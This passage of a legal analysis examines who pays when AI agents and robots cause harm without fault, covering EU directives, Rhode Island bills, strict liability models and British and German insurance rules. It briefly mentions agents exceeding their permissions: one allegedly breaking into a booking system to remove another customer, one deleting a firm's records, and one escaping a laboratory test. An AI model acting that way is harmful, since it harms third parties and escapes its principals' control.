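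Companies can also use contracts to make customers bear financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this for losses from an AI agent. The directive does not prevent this, because it covers injuries to people and not lost money. A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person for losses that the directive does cover.

### Which countries are ready

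A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states will probably miss it. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), and twelve other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

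Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A person injured in a country that is late to adopt the new rules may have to rely on the old national law for now, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

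The national laws will also differ. The draft laws in Finland and Sweden drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for difficult cases, so a claimant there might only have to show that proof was difficult. Lanphear and colleagues, who write from a defence lawyer's perspective, doubt that the directive permits this and expect claimants to sue in the most favourable country.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

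In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Product liability mainly reaches manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but this directive would also have helped people who sued a careless deployer or user. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did or failed to do, if the claimant proved the carelessness and a causal link was reasonably likely.

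For example, suppose a deployer ignores an instruction to check an agent's permissions, and the agent later deletes a customer's files. The customer can prove the omission but not that it led to the deletion. The presumption would have required the deployer to show that the omission did not cause the deletion. A company could also have used the presumption, for any loss that national law compensates, which might have included some pure economic losses. But the presumption would not have helped the cyclist, because nobody was careless in that case.

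The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. That is a weak answer for victims, because the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI and gives injured people no general right to compensation.

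Jahangir (2026) points out in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that agents may also cause harm during testing, before anyone sells them. The Product Liability Directive excuses a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An agent that escaped from a laboratory test and damaged someone's property might therefore fall outside the directive. Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover testing and development.

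### Harm without a defect

A product can injure someone without being defective, even under the European test. People are entitled to expect reasonable safety, but not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Suppose delivery vans injure 20 people per million deliveries, and robots that meet every accepted standard injure 3. If nobody knows how to build a safer robot, a developer could argue that the public has no right to expect one. The cyclist would answer that people are entitled to expect a robot not to swerve into them, even if such accidents are rare.

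Courts could accept either argument. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports the cyclist, but it explains the test for a defect and cannot replace it. If judges treated every harmful surprise as a defect, developers would be liable for nearly everything their agents did. That would be close to liability without a defect, which the next section considers. If judges accepted the comparison with vans, the three people the robots injured would receive nothing under the directive. According to the recitals, harm does occur without a defect, and some member states already compensate people harmed in this way by medicines.

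## Making the developer or deployer pay for the harm that remains

If well-made robots injure three people per million deliveries and nobody knows how to build safer ones, those three people may lose both negligence and product liability claims. A legislature could still make someone pay them regardless of fault, a rule called strict liability. The main candidates are the developer, who can make the next robots safer, and the deployer, who decides where and how often to use the current ones.

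### Manufacturer residual liability

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule for robots that a person still partly controls, called manufacturer residual liability. They treat the operator as one party, which in the cyclist's case is the deployer and its supervisor together. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

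| | Victim careful | Victim careless |
|---|---|---|
| Operator careful | Manufacturer pays | Victim bears the loss |
| Operator careless | Operator pays | Depends on the local negligence rule |

In the last case, the operator pays for the whole loss if courts consider only the operator's conduct. Under contributory negligence the victim bears all of it, and under comparative negligence the two share it.

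The rule applies when a robot's decision causes the harm, as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and cuts it out. Ordinary law would still govern brake failures, which could injure someone whether a person or a robot was driving. The most important addition is what Guerra and colleagues call design limitations, where a robot behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw. The cyclist's collision seems to be this type of accident, so the developer would owe the $200,000.

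To work out how people would respond to the rule, Guerra and colleagues add up what accidents and their prevention cost society:

(*wz* ÷ *r*) × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*

- *w* is how much the operator uses the robot.
- *z* is how much the victim does whatever exposes them to it, such as cycling.
- *x* and *y* are the care that the operator and the victim take, measured by its cost per unit of activity.
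- *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as either of them takes more care.
- *L* is the loss if an accident happens.
- *r* is what the manufacturer spends on research and on producing a safer robot.

The first term is the expected loss from accidents, and the other three are the costs of preventing them. The cost of care is multiplied by the amount of activity because care is needed on every trip. The cost of research is not, because a safer algorithm stays safe however many trips the robots make. Society does best when the value that both sides get from their activities exceeds these four costs by as much as possible. That requires the manufacturer to keep spending on research until the last dollar saves one dollar in expected losses.

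### A numerical example

Suppose a manufacturer's robots work in one city, each collision costs $200,000 (an invented figure), and everyone takes due care. Under the formula, doubling the research budget halves the expected loss.

| Research per year | Collisions per year | Losses per year | Research plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 12 | $2,400,000 | $2,550,000 |
| $300,000 | 6 | $1,200,000 | $1,500,000 |
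| $600,000 | 3 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $1,200,000 | 1.5 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |

A manufacturer that never paid for accidents would save money by choosing the first row, or by spending even less. The threat of a negligence claim might not change that choice, because a cyclist would find it hard to prove that the research was inadequate. Under residual liability, the manufacturer pays the amount in the last column. It will therefore spend $600,000 on research, which is also the cheapest choice for society, because another $600,000 would prevent only $300,000 in losses.

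The operator still has a reason to be careful. Suppose attentive supervision costs $100,000 a year, and neglecting it would raise the number of collisions from three to six. A careful operator pays only the $100,000, but a careless one pays for all six collisions, or $1.2 million. Cyclists have a similar reason to ride carefully, since a careless cyclist would lose a claim worth $200,000.

But a careful operator has no reason to use the robots less, because the manufacturer pays for the injuries. If the robots make 600,000 deliveries a year, the average delivery causes $1 in expected injuries, which the operator can ignore. Robots can record their own use, so Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to pass the cost on through a fee for each trip or mile. Safer robots would have lower fees, so the operators who used robots most would have the strongest reason to replace old ones. Nobody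 would charge cyclists for riding near robots, so the model predicts a little too much cycling. The researchers accept this because they think robot safety matters more than the victims' level of activity.

Their claim that the safest robots would be the cheapest is true only up to a point. In the example, a manufacturer that spent $600,000 on research would have lower total costs than one that spent $300,000 or $1.2 million.

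### When the assumptions fail

No country uses the rule, so Guerra and colleagues describe their conclusions as theoretical conjectures. In their model, courts always know who was careful. If courts instead wrongly blamed the supervisor in half of all accidents, the manufacturer would expect to pay only half the losses, and its cheapest choice would be to spend about $424,000 on research. Collisions would rise from 3 a year to about 4.2.

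The manufacturer would have a strong incentive to look for carelessness. Guerra and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the manufacturer would install cameras and decision logs and understands the robot better than a victim does. But the manufacturer would also choose what to record, and it would save $200,000 for each supervisor it could blame, so the rule could encourage moral crumple zones.

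Real carelessness would weaken the manufacturer's incentives in the same way as mistaken findings of carelessness. In the model, everyone takes care because carelessness is so expensive. The experiments on automation complacency suggest that many supervisors will lapse anyway. A manufacturer that owes nothing after a lapse has no financial reason to fit brakes that would protect cyclists when a supervisor lapses. The EU's Product Liability Directive is better in this respect, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim.

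The outcome also depends on which kinds of carelessness release the manufacturer. Suppose the supervisor in the cyclist case was reading messages but could not have reacted within 1.5 seconds anyway. If any carelessness were enough, the manufacturer would owe nothing, and the claim against the operator would fail because the carelessness did not cause the harm, so the cyclist would get nothing. Guerra and colleagues avoid this result when they describe the rule, because they require the operator's negligence to be the main cause of the harm. In their equations, however, a careless operator pays for every accident.

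Finally, the model has a single manufacturer, so it doesn't show how the firms that build a robot or agent would share the cost. In the PocketOS deletion, one company had made the AI model, another the coding tool, and a third ran the servers that carried out the command. A court would have to decide which of them was the manufacturer before it could apply the rule. Some manufacturers will also have gone out of business by the time their robots injure someone. For these old robots, the researchers suggest treating continued use as negligent, or having inspectors withdraw them from service. Both measures might prevent accidents, but inspections would not compensate anyone.

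### Paying damages to the state

The economist Steven Shavell proposed a different rule in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). As Guerra and colleagues summarise it, liability for accidents with automated vehicles would be strict, but the damages would go to the state instead of the victim.

Making the company pay damages to the state instead of the victim can make sense. A company that has to pay $200,000 for each collision has the same reason to prevent collisions whoever receives the money, but a victim who expects full compensation has less reason to avoid danger. If two self-driving cars collide, for example, each owner's decision to make the trip contributed to the accident. When damages go to the state, each owner still bears their own loss and also has to consider the other's. The rule therefore addresses the victims' level of activity,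 which manufacturer residual liability does not.

Shavell's rule would be bad for the cyclist, who would need insurance or savings to pay for treatment. Guerra and colleagues also point out that victims who receive nothing have no incentive to sue. If half of them didn't sue, and no public agency found the missing cases, a manufacturer would again expect to pay only half the losses, which would affect its research budget in the same way as when courts blame the wrong person. The rule seems best suited to roads where nearly every vehicle is automated and insured, and where the vehicles report their own crashes.

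### Rhode Island's two bills

The Rhode Island General Assembly has considered two bills, H5224 (2025) and H8052 (2026), both titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, that would make developers liable for harm that no user is responsible for. Under both, a developer would be liable "regardless of the degree of care" it took if its AI caused an injury by behaving in a way that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. This applies only if neither the user nor any intermediary who modified the system is responsible for the behaviour in the way the bill specifies.

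| | H5224 (2025) | H8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Very large models, generally those costing over $100 million to train, and versions derived from them | Any AI system |
| Injured people | Only people who weren't using the AI | Users and others |
| Condition about the user and intermediaries | They neither intended the AI's conduct nor could reasonably have anticipated it | They neither intended the conduct nor caused it by negligence |
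| Effect of the defences | Defeat the new strict liability | Defeat every claim, including ordinary negligence |

The change in the condition about users matters a great deal when nobody is at fault. A delivery company that expects three collisions a year can reasonably anticipate that a robot will someday swerve into a cyclist. Under H5224, that foreseeability might have released the developer from liability even though the delivery company was not negligent, leaving nobody to pay. The problem would have grown as companies published more accident data, because users could then have anticipated more accidents. Under H8052, the developer avoids liability only if a user or intermediary intended the conduct or was careless.

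Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, which is a difficult test to apply to a machine. Under both bills, the court considers what state of mind a person would have had if they had acted as the AI did in similar circumstances, and presumes that the AI had the same one unless the developer persuades the court otherwise. The developer can't defend itself by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

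An incident in Australia shows how this might work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man's agent allegedly broke into the booking system for a full fitness class and removed another customer to make room for him. A person who did that would have meant to break in, so a Rhode Island court would presume the agent did too. The developer might rebut the presumption with logs showing that the system had offered the agent the other customer's place and that the agent had not bypassed any security.

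### Two absolute defences

Under H8052, the developer has an absolute defence if it proves that the AI met the standard of care for humans performing the same function. It has another if the injury resulted from a "capabilities failure", meaning that the AI did less than its user intended or could reasonably have expected, but a person who acted the same way would not have committed a tort or crime. For example, a hospital might reasonably expect its AI to find tumours that no doctor could see. If the AI missed one, this defence would apply, because a doctor who missed the same tumour would not have been negligent.

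The defences in H8052 also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes, so they matter even though a claimant suing under the bill already has to show that the AI's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. Suppose a developer negligently leaves out a cheap automatic brake, and its robot then hits a child who ran in front of it too suddenly for a careful human to stop. The brake would have saved the child. Under existing law, the family could sue the developer for leaving it out. Under H8052, the developer could answer that the robot did as well as a careful human would have done, and the family would lose that claim, which H5224 would have preserved.

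The defences in H8052 also have a drafting problem. They refer to a "covered model", which H5224 defined but H8052 does not. A court would probably read this to mean any AI system, but a claimant could argue that no model is covered and that the defences therefore protect nobody.

### The delivery robot under H8052

A person steering a delivery robot who swerved into a cyclist for no reason would almost certainly be negligent. The cyclist could therefore meet the main condition without showing that the robot was defective or that the developer should have tested it more. The deployer followed its instructions and the supervisor was attentive, so no negligence by the user caused the swerve. The developer would owe the cyclist $200,000.

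The result would probably be the same if the supervisor had been reading messages. The bill requires the AI's conduct, not just the injury, to result from the user's negligence, and the supervisor's reading did not make the robot swerve. The result is less clear if the supervisor had 6 seconds to stop the robot and ignored it. A court that looked only at the initial swerve would still hold the developer liable, but a court that treated the whole 6 seconds as the robot's conduct might blame the user.

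H8052 would not cover the whole residual loss. Suppose that in two of the three collisions a year the robot swerves for no reason, and in the third it brakes as quickly as a careful human but still hits a cyclist who has fallen in front of it. The manufacturer would pay for all three under manufacturer residual liability, whereas under H8052 the developer would pay $400,000 for the first two and nothing for the third. The bill so gives developers no reason to build robots that react faster than people, although faster reactions could be one of the main benefits of automation.

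The business that lost its order records would have a harder case than the cyclist. H8052 covers "all injuries", but only if the conduct would satisfy the elements of negligence or another wrong had a person done it. Because the loss is purely economic, a careless human might not have been liable for it. The business would do better to argue that the deletion resembled an intentional wrong or a crime, such as tampering with someone else's computer.

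Neither bill became law. On 11 February 2025, a House committee recommended holding H5224 for further study, and on 26 March 2026 it did the same with H8052. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists among the year's failures a House bill for "individuals injured by artificial intelligence", a description that matches the official one for H8052.

### Weil's case and the industry's objections

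The law professor Gabriel Weil gives a broader argument for making developers pay in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow for advanced AI because it depends on identifying a precaution the developer failed to take, and nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. A developer could follow the best current practice and still create a large risk for outsiders. It might reduce that risk by doing more research or delaying a release, but courts are unlikely to find it negligent for not doing so. Under strict liability, the developer would have to take the expected harm into account whether or not a court could identify the right precaution.

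Weil is most concerned about harms so large that no company could pay for them. Suppose a developer's agent causes $1 million in damage, and the behaviour responsible had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage instead. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion after it happened. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in the smaller case to reflect the larger risk. The 1 in 10,000 chance would be hard to estimate, however, because there is no record of past disasters to base it on. Weil's argument for ordinary strict liability does not depend on that estimate, since the cyclist's loss is already known when the case reaches court.

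TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, opposed H8052 in a letter to the committee. It argued that holding developers liable however careful they were "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". The numerical example shows why this is mostly wrong. A strictly liable developer saves $200,000 by preventing a $200,000 injury, so it gains from safety research even though a court won't consider how careful it was. Under negligence, a developer that has done enough to satisfy a court saves nothing by preventing further injuries. But TechNet's argument is more plausible if developers can't pay the damages they owe, because a start-up with $1 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $1 million or $50 million in harm.

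TechNet's objection about open-source models is stronger. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to use could be liable for injuries involving a version it has never seen. It also can't charge each user for the risk, which is how Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to recover their costs and discourage excessive use. Such a developer might sensibly stop publishing models. Weil could reply, correctly, that society is better off without a free model that causes more harm than good. But the developer of a free model would pay for the harm and receive almost none of the benefit, so it might also withdraw a model that does far more good than harm.

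TechNet also called the presumed mental state an unworkable legal fiction. The fiction seems manageable, because a court can ask what a person would have intended without deciding whether software intends anything. Choosing which human to compare an AI with is harder. A general-purpose agent might write code, negotiate a price and make a medical appointment within an hour, and the standard of care would presumably change with each task. There is also no human standard for work that no person could do, such as supervising 10,000 machines at once. TechNet is right that litigants would spend a lot of money arguing about this.

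The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that a developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use its model. Deployers often know more about the particular use and can monitor it better, so the coalition would make each party responsible for the steps it controls. H8052 partly does this already, since negligence by a user or intermediary can release the developer. The coalition's principle doesn't settle who should pay when each party has handled its own steps carefully, as with the cyclist's $200,000 bill, where the developer trained the robot properly and the deployer chose sensible routes.

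Rose (2026), a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy, argued in testimony for the bill that the newness of AI is a reason for accountability rather than an excuse from it. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to make fortunes from AI. This fairness argument applies to anyone who profits from an agent, including the deployer.

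### Charging the deployer like an employer

If the delivery company had employed a human courier who carelessly rode into the cyclist, it would have been vicariously liable, however well it had chosen and trained the courier. When it replaces the courier with a robot, it keeps the delivery revenue but may no longer have to pay for collisions. The company's choice to use a robot seems a poor reason to make the cyclist bear the $200,000 loss.

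The legal scholar Anat Lior develops this comparison in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). Lior argues that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of a person or company, the principal, and hold the principal strictly liable for harm the system does, much as an employer is liable for harm done by an employee. The AI would not need legal personality or money of its own. Lior later used network theory, the study of how the members of a system are connected, to support strict liability and help identify who should bear it. In the cyclist's case, the most obvious principal is the deployer, because the robot was making the deployer's deliveries.

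The analogy between a deployer and an employer is imperfect because a robot can't commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. A court or legislature would have to ask whether a human courier would have been negligent in doing the same thing, as in the Rhode Island bills. Without that test, the deployer would be liable for more than an employer is, since an employer owes nothing when a careful courier hits someone.

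An employer can retrain or dismiss a careless courier, but the delivery company can't retrain the robot's model. The developer can, and may change the whole fleet's behaviour overnight with an update. In that respect the developer resembles an agency that supplies couriers and keeps training them. Courts sometimes have to decide whether an agency or its client was in charge of a temporary worker. Here, the deployer controls the routes, hours and speed, while the developer controls how the robot responds to a cyclist. Employer-style liability is therefore a better argument for making *someone* pay than for choosing the deployer over the developer.

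Charging the deployer would also remove one reason to blame the supervisor. Under manufacturer residual liability, a manufacturer saves money by proving that the supervisor was careless. A strictly liable deployer owes the cyclist the same amount whether or not its supervisor was careless, though it might still dismiss the supervisor to protect its reputation.

### Are AI agents abnormally dangerous?

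American courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In the American Law Institute's summary of the law on physical harm, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The first condition comes close to describing a failure without fault. Whoever carries on the activity has to pay, which could mean a deployer as well as a developer.

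Delivery robots probably do not qualify. They cause three injuries per million deliveries, which is hard to call a highly significant risk when vans cause 20. They will also become common, as cars did, if they succeed commercially. The business that lost its order records could not rely on the doctrine, because its harm was not physical. Weil thinks courts could apply the doctrine to the training and deployment of the most advanced models. That is more plausible, since the possible harm is far larger and only a few companies build such models, but courts would be extending a doctrine they have generally kept narrow. Ordinary employers and sellers of defective products already often pay without having been careless, which TechNet overlooks when it objects that strict liability is "typically reserved for inherently dangerous activities."

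### Does it help to charge someone who couldn't prevent the harm?

A deployer that could not have stopped the robot may seem the wrong party to charge. Liability is partly meant to prevent accidents, and a $200,000 bill would not make the supervisor react faster. If the deployer had already taken every sensible precaution, making it pay would appear to move the loss from one blameless party to another without making anyone safer.

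Even a deployer that isn't at fault could have used the robot less, or in different places. Courts rarely consider this in a negligence case, because they can't easily judge how many deliveries a company should make. If negligence law does not require a precaution, only the party who will bear the remaining loss has an incentive to take it. Guerra and colleagues attribute this principle, in a footnote, to a 1980 article by Shavell.

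Suppose the fleet makes half of its 600,000 yearly deliveries on busy streets and half on quiet ones. Each robot delivery costs the company $0.80 less than one made on foot, and couriers on foot injure nobody.

| | Busy streets | Quiet streets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per year | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Collisions per year | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected injuries per delivery | $1.80 | $0.20 |
| Saving per robot delivery | $0.80 | $0.80 |
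| Worth using robots? | No | Yes |

A company that doesn't pay for injuries will use robots everywhere. If it has to pay, it will keep them off busy streets, because doing so gives up $240,000 in savings but avoids $540,000 in injury costs. This prevents nine tenths of the collisions, even though nobody reacts any faster.

A manufacturer could produce the same result by charging $1.80 for deliveries on busy streets and $0.20 on quiet ones. If it charged the average of $1 everywhere, the company would stop using robots, even on the quiet streets where they are worth using. Deployers usually know more about local conditions, which is a good reason to charge them directly. But Guerra and colleagues argue that developers can pass costs down to deployers more easily than deployers can pass them up, because use is easy to measure and safety is not. A deployer that paid for every collision might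 want a safer robot but be unable to tell which one to buy. Whom to charge therefore depends partly on whether better robots or better decisions about where to use them would prevent more accidents, and there is little evidence about this for most AI agents.

Making only robot companies pay for every injury could also do harm if the alternative to robots is more dangerous. Assume again that vans injure 20 people per million deliveries and robots injure 3, with an average loss of $200,000. A strictly liable robot company would pay $0.60 per delivery. If victims of van accidents could prove carelessness in only 2 of the 20 cases, a van company would pay $0.40. A firm choosing between them might then use vans, even though they injure nearly seven times as many people. The best remedy would be to make van companies pay for all their injuries too, but a legislature that is only considering AI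 is unlikely to do that.

### Proposals to charge one or both

American politicians are arguing about the same choice. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts warn that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) expects this policy to cause disputes over who should pay.

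Several proposals concentrate on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them over harm by their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has published a model state law that makes developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempts deployers and users. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that someone was supposed to be supervising. If several such developers contributed to a model, the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The model law would not help the cyclist, whose injury is serious but not catastrophic.

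Other proposals would also hold deployers liable. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents liable for hacking incidents. Under the more limited AI LEAD Act, deployers may be liable for misusing an AI system or modifying it without permission, but they can ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

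A similar arrangement could work for the residual loss. The cyclist can easily identify the deployer, but the developer may be abroad or bankrupt. If the cyclist could claim the $200,000 from either company, the deployer might pay first and then recover some or all of it from the developer under their contract. The deployer would then have a reason to choose a developer likely to stay in business, and the cyclist would not have to find out which of two careful companies had more control over the swerve.

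## Paying the victim first through insurance and compensation funds

A company that owes the cyclist $200,000 may dispute the claim for years or have no money to pay it. Liability insurance solves only the second problem, and it pays nothing if neither the deployer nor the developer is legally liable. Some legal systems therefore pay injured people first and work out afterwards who should bear the cost. They either make an insurer liable even when the policyholder is not, or create a no-fault scheme such as New Zealand's.

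### A claim under Britain's 2018 Act

Compulsory insurance changed British accident law long before cars could drive themselves. Victims had to show that a driver was negligent, but Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, describes how judges raised the standard of care until liability was almost strict, partly because they knew that an insurer would pay. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, which a learner can't meet. This approach compensates many victims, but it works only when there is a driver whom a court can find negligent.

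The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, makes an automated vehicle's insurer directly liable to the victim if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain. The vehicle must be on the government's official list. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the vehicle need only have partly caused the accident. The rule also protects the person in the driving seat, whose own injuries ordinary motor insurance usually doesn't cover.

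The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property, but not damage to the vehicle itself, to goods it carries for payment or to property in the insured person's custody. For other property, the insurer's liability is capped at the limit for compulsory motor insurance, currently £1.2 million per accident. A public body that is exempt from insuring its vehicle pays as owner.

Suppose a listed vehicle injures the cyclist while driving itself, and the loss is again $200,000. The table shows what the insurer would owe and from whom it could then recover the money.

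| Circumstances | Insurer pays the cyclist | Insurer can recover from |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was careless and the vehicle had no defect | $200,000 | Nobody |
| The vehicle was defective | $200,000 | The producer |
| A careless motorist also contributed | $200,000 | The motorist, through the motorist's insurer |
| The cyclist was 20 percent responsible | $160,000 | Nobody, unless someone else is liable |
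| The owner ignored a safety-critical software update | $200,000 | The owner, as far as the policy allows |

An owner injured after ignoring such an update may get less or nothing, because the policy can exclude that loss. A person in charge of the vehicle also gets nothing if the accident happened wholly because they negligently let it drive itself when that was inappropriate.

The insurer can pursue others once a judgment, an arbitration award or a binding agreement has fixed what it owes the victim, but it acquires only the victim's rights. If the cyclist couldn't have won against the developer, the insurer can't either, so it bears the loss and spreads it over its customers' premiums. Vehicle owners as a group therefore pay for failures that are nobody's fault.

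### Supervised machines fall outside the rule

The invented delivery robot would not qualify under the 2018 Act, which treats a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored". The robot relies on a supervisor in a control room, so it needs monitoring, as does a car with driver assistance like the Tesla in *Benavides*. Their victims still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

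The definition is also hard to apply when a vehicle hands control to a person. Goudkamp points out that it may be unclear who was driving at that moment, though the victim at least knows which insurer to approach, because a single policy has to cover both the person and the automation. If everyone was careful, the insurer still pays if the automation was driving, but may owe nothing if the person was.

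Schedule 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will replace this definition. A vehicle will be driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised automation feature switched on, and a log can establish whether it was. In its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Department for Transport considers making companies keep the relevant records for 39 months. That covers the three years in which people can usually bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data.

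### Protecting the person in the driving seat

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also changes who can face prosecution. It creates the role of user-in-charge, someone in an authorised vehicle who could take control but is letting the automation drive. The vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so the user-in-charge is not expected to supervise it.

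Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives users-in-charge immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives. The immunity also covers an offence that happens just after the vehicle returns control, provided the vehicle caused it and the person then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would. If the car hands over control half a second before it runs a red light, the person commits no offence by failing to stop in time. This removes one way a person can become a moral crumple zone, but drivers who are required to watch the road don't get this immunity.

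The immunity doesn't cover being drunk or unlicensed, leaving the vehicle parked illegally, or failing to pay a toll. It also doesn't cover someone who tampers with the vehicle so that the automation works where it shouldn't. It doesn't affect civil claims. Defendants must prove that they were the user-in-charge, so they may depend on the vehicle's records as much as an injured person does.

Most importantly, the immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. Regulations must ensure that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive this "transition demand" and has enough time to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely during that time. If nobody responds, it must still handle the situation safely, and if it fails to, the person stays immune for what results.

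The Act does not specify how many seconds a supervisor must have to take over. International rules for one type of lane-keeping system require at least 10, which would be enough for nine of the ten invented supervisors, whose takeover times ranged from 2 to 18 seconds. The vehicle must also cope if nobody responds, which protects everyone else on the road when the tenth supervisor is too slow. The call for evidence takes a similar approach to vehicles with no user-in-charge. Remote staff might identify an object or suggest a path, but safety should not depend on their help.

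### Rules waiting for vehicles

The British scheme has had almost no practical test. In May 2026, the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed no vehicles, so the insurer-first rule had no vehicles to apply to in its first five years. Vehicles in a new pilot scheme must be on the list, according to Mondaq's *Self driving vehicles take to the road*, so they may produce the first claims.

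Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that applications for the pilots opened on 22 May 2026, a week after the part of the 2024 Act on passenger services came into force. In July, much of the rest of the Act still depended on further regulations, and the government was consulting on the safety standard for authorising vehicles. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it has official approval. The *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the full Act into effect in 2027.

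### Germany charges the vehicle's keeper

German law would compensate many of the people whom the British rule leaves out. Section 7 of the German *Road Traffic Act* makes a vehicle's keeper, usually the person or company that runs it at their own expense, strictly liable for the injuries and property damage it causes in operation. The keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure, but not by proving that everyone took care. This applies whether a person, a driver-assistance system or a fully autonomous system was steering. The keeper must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

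The driver, by contrast, is liable only if at fault, but fault is presumed unless the driver disproves it. The motoring club ACE argues that drivers who have handed control to an automated system generally can't have been at fault, because they had no actual power over the car. A remote "technical supervisor" of an autonomous vehicle is liable only under the general law of negligence. A summary in *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr* (2023), a paper for Germany's annual road-law conference, the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, supports bringing this supervisor under the special road-traffic rules.

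The keeper's strict liability for one accident is capped at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. Both limits double when a highly automated or autonomous driving function causes the accident. A victim whose losses exceed the cap can claim the rest only by proving fault. The losses of one badly injured cyclist are unlikely to reach €10 million, but many people hurt in the same accident might have to share that amount.

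The keeper of a delivery robot would normally be the deployer, which could pass the cost to the developer only by contract or by proving that the developer was liable. However, keepers are not strictly liable for vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, and the hypothetical robot travels at about 14 km/h. A 2021 amendment removed this exception for vehicles driving themselves under Germany's rules on autonomous vehicles. A robot that needs a supervisor ready to take over might not fall under those rules, and the cyclist could then have to prove fault.

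### Two tiers for airline passengers

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which governs most international flights, combines strict liability with a reversed burden of proof. An airline is liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury caused by an accident on board or while boarding or leaving the plane. For damages up to a set limit, the airline can't defend itself by showing that it took care. Above the limit, it must pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. In either case, a passenger's own negligence can reduce the award.

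Since December 2024, the limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) per passenger, or roughly $200,000. If a passenger's death causes a loss of $1 million, the family is certain of about $200,000, and the airline has to justify withholding the other $800,000. The first tier is the basic compensation airlines owed the families of passengers on flights such as Flight 447. European law also requires airlines to make an advance payment within 15 days of identifying the person entitled to it. The airline can later seek to recover the money from others, such as the aircraft's manufacturer.

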